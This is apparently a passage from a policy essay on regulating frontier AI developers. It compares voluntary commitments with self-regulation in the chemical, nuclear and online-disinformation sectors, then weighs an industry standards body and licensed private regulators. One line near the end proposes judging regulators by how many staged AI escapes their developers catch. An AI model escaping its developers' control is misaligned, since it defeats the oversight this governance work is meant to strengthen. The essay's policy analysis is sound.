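Companies can also take promises back more easily than they can remove pollution equipment. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, one reason it gave was a political climate hostile to regulation. That fits the model, in which companies offer less when legislation becomes less likely, though Anthropic's fear of competitors would have led to the same decision. The model fits less well when companies support binding rules, as Anthropic did with SB 53.

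### Evidence from other industries

The American chemical industry started the Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association promised to follow codes on safety and pollution, but for many years the association had no outside inspections and did not punish members that ignored the codes.

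*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the programme's results by following roughly 3,600 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical release by its toxicity. Companies in the programme were dirtier than comparable companies outside it and improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

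Later research found that the programme had worked better on accidents than on pollution. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership increased plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to similar plants. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69 per cent, or about three a year for every 100 plants.

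One explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own property, while pollution mostly harms other people. AI companies may likewise work harder to prevent an embarrassing break-in than to reduce a risk that falls mainly on the public. The comparison is limited because researchers could measure the programme only by using the toxic release reports that federal law required from chemical plants, and AI companies publish no comparable data.

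*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when such promises work, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act. Some sites had committed to find, report and correct their own violations. These sites were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

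This supports using inspectors as well as voluntary promises. It also suggests that promises will do least to improve the companies that most need to change. But these inspectors enforced established limits on pollution, whereas AI regulators have no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is.

Nuclear power is a more encouraging example. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Teams that include staff from other plants inspect each site about every two years. The institute grades the plants and discusses the results privately with chief executives, and the industry's shared insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to about one by 1990, although the federal regulator also became stricter in this period.

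The institute still needed the regulator. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) recounts how the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. The institute's pressure helped to force out the company's leaders only after the closure.

In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed something similar for AI, with American and Chinese companies testing one another's models before release. But electricity companies mostly served separate areas, so they lost little by sharing their methods. AI developers compete for the same customers, and the testing would give rivals a close look at their products. They also have no federal regulator that can shut them down if peer pressure fails.

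The European Union's code on disinformation is the closest example of a voluntary code becoming part of a law. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others agreed to it in 2018. The European Commission found in 2020 that companies had applied it inconsistently, and 34 signatories adopted a more detailed version in 2022. In July 2025 that version became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. Signing is still voluntary, but the annual audits of the largest platforms now cover the commitments they make under the code.

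Experience with a weak code helped the Commission obtain a better one. But Twitter left it in 2023, and Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, found that by January 2025 the largest platforms had dropped about 31 per cent of the measures they had accepted in 2022. Companies may make fewer promises as those promises get closer to becoming legally binding, much as Anthropic put less into the framework it wrote for California.

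The process also took almost seven years. Seven years before December 2026, OpenAI's most capable public language model was GPT-2, which often became incoherent within a page. Lawmakers who wait that long for a voluntary AI code to mature could end up writing rules for obsolete systems.

### A standards body under government oversight

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a quicker transition. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* suggests a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers. The industry would provide most of its funding, and independent experts and people from open-source AI would sit on the board.

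The body would use regularly updated tests to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the review had proved effective, a model would have to pass it before the developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were among those who praised Hassabis' idea for an AI standards body, Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, according to Rubio-Licht.

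Its main attraction is that developers could begin without waiting for Congress, then bring in the companies that refused to join. Government oversight could also reduce the legal risk of a joint slowdown. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that the New York Stock Exchange could fix brokers' commissions without breaking competition law, because Congress had given a federal regulator power over those commissions. A purely private body would not have the same protection.

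The weakest point is the move from voluntary to compulsory review. Hassabis does not specify who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when, so developers could remain in the voluntary stage for years. A law could solve this by making review compulsory on a set date unless the government found a serious fault in the tests.

FINRA also oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can expel one without losing much income. A body funded by five or six AI developers might hesitate to fail an important model. A compulsory levy would help, because developers could not withhold money after a bad result. The body would also need authority over training and testing, where the break-ins of summer 2026 began.

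Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. Bogen also wants common measurement standards, a way to tell the relevant people about failed checks, and a duty to correct the problems. Hassabis's compulsory stage, but not his voluntary one, would provide some of this.

### Private regulators with a government licence

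Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a system of competing private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Every developer would have to buy supervision from a licensed regulator, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that missed its targets.

Officials would not need to know how to test a frontier model, and the regulators could change their methods without waiting for a new law. But developers may choose the regulator that is easiest to satisfy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and many investments with top ratings turned out to be very risky.

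The government is supposed to prevent this by checking results, but catastrophes are too rare for that to work on its own. Suppose a careless regulator supervises five developers, each with an independent 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe every year. The regulator would still have a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without one. The government would have to judge the regulator on more frequent events, such as how many staged escapes its developers catch. It could also assign regulators to developers so that no developer could choose a lenient one.

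California has adopted part of this approach. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws that set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Certification can keep out unqualified evaluators, but Hadfield and Clark's proposal would also require every developer to submit to a certified one. Illinois will come closer to that requirement in 2028, when its annual audits begin.
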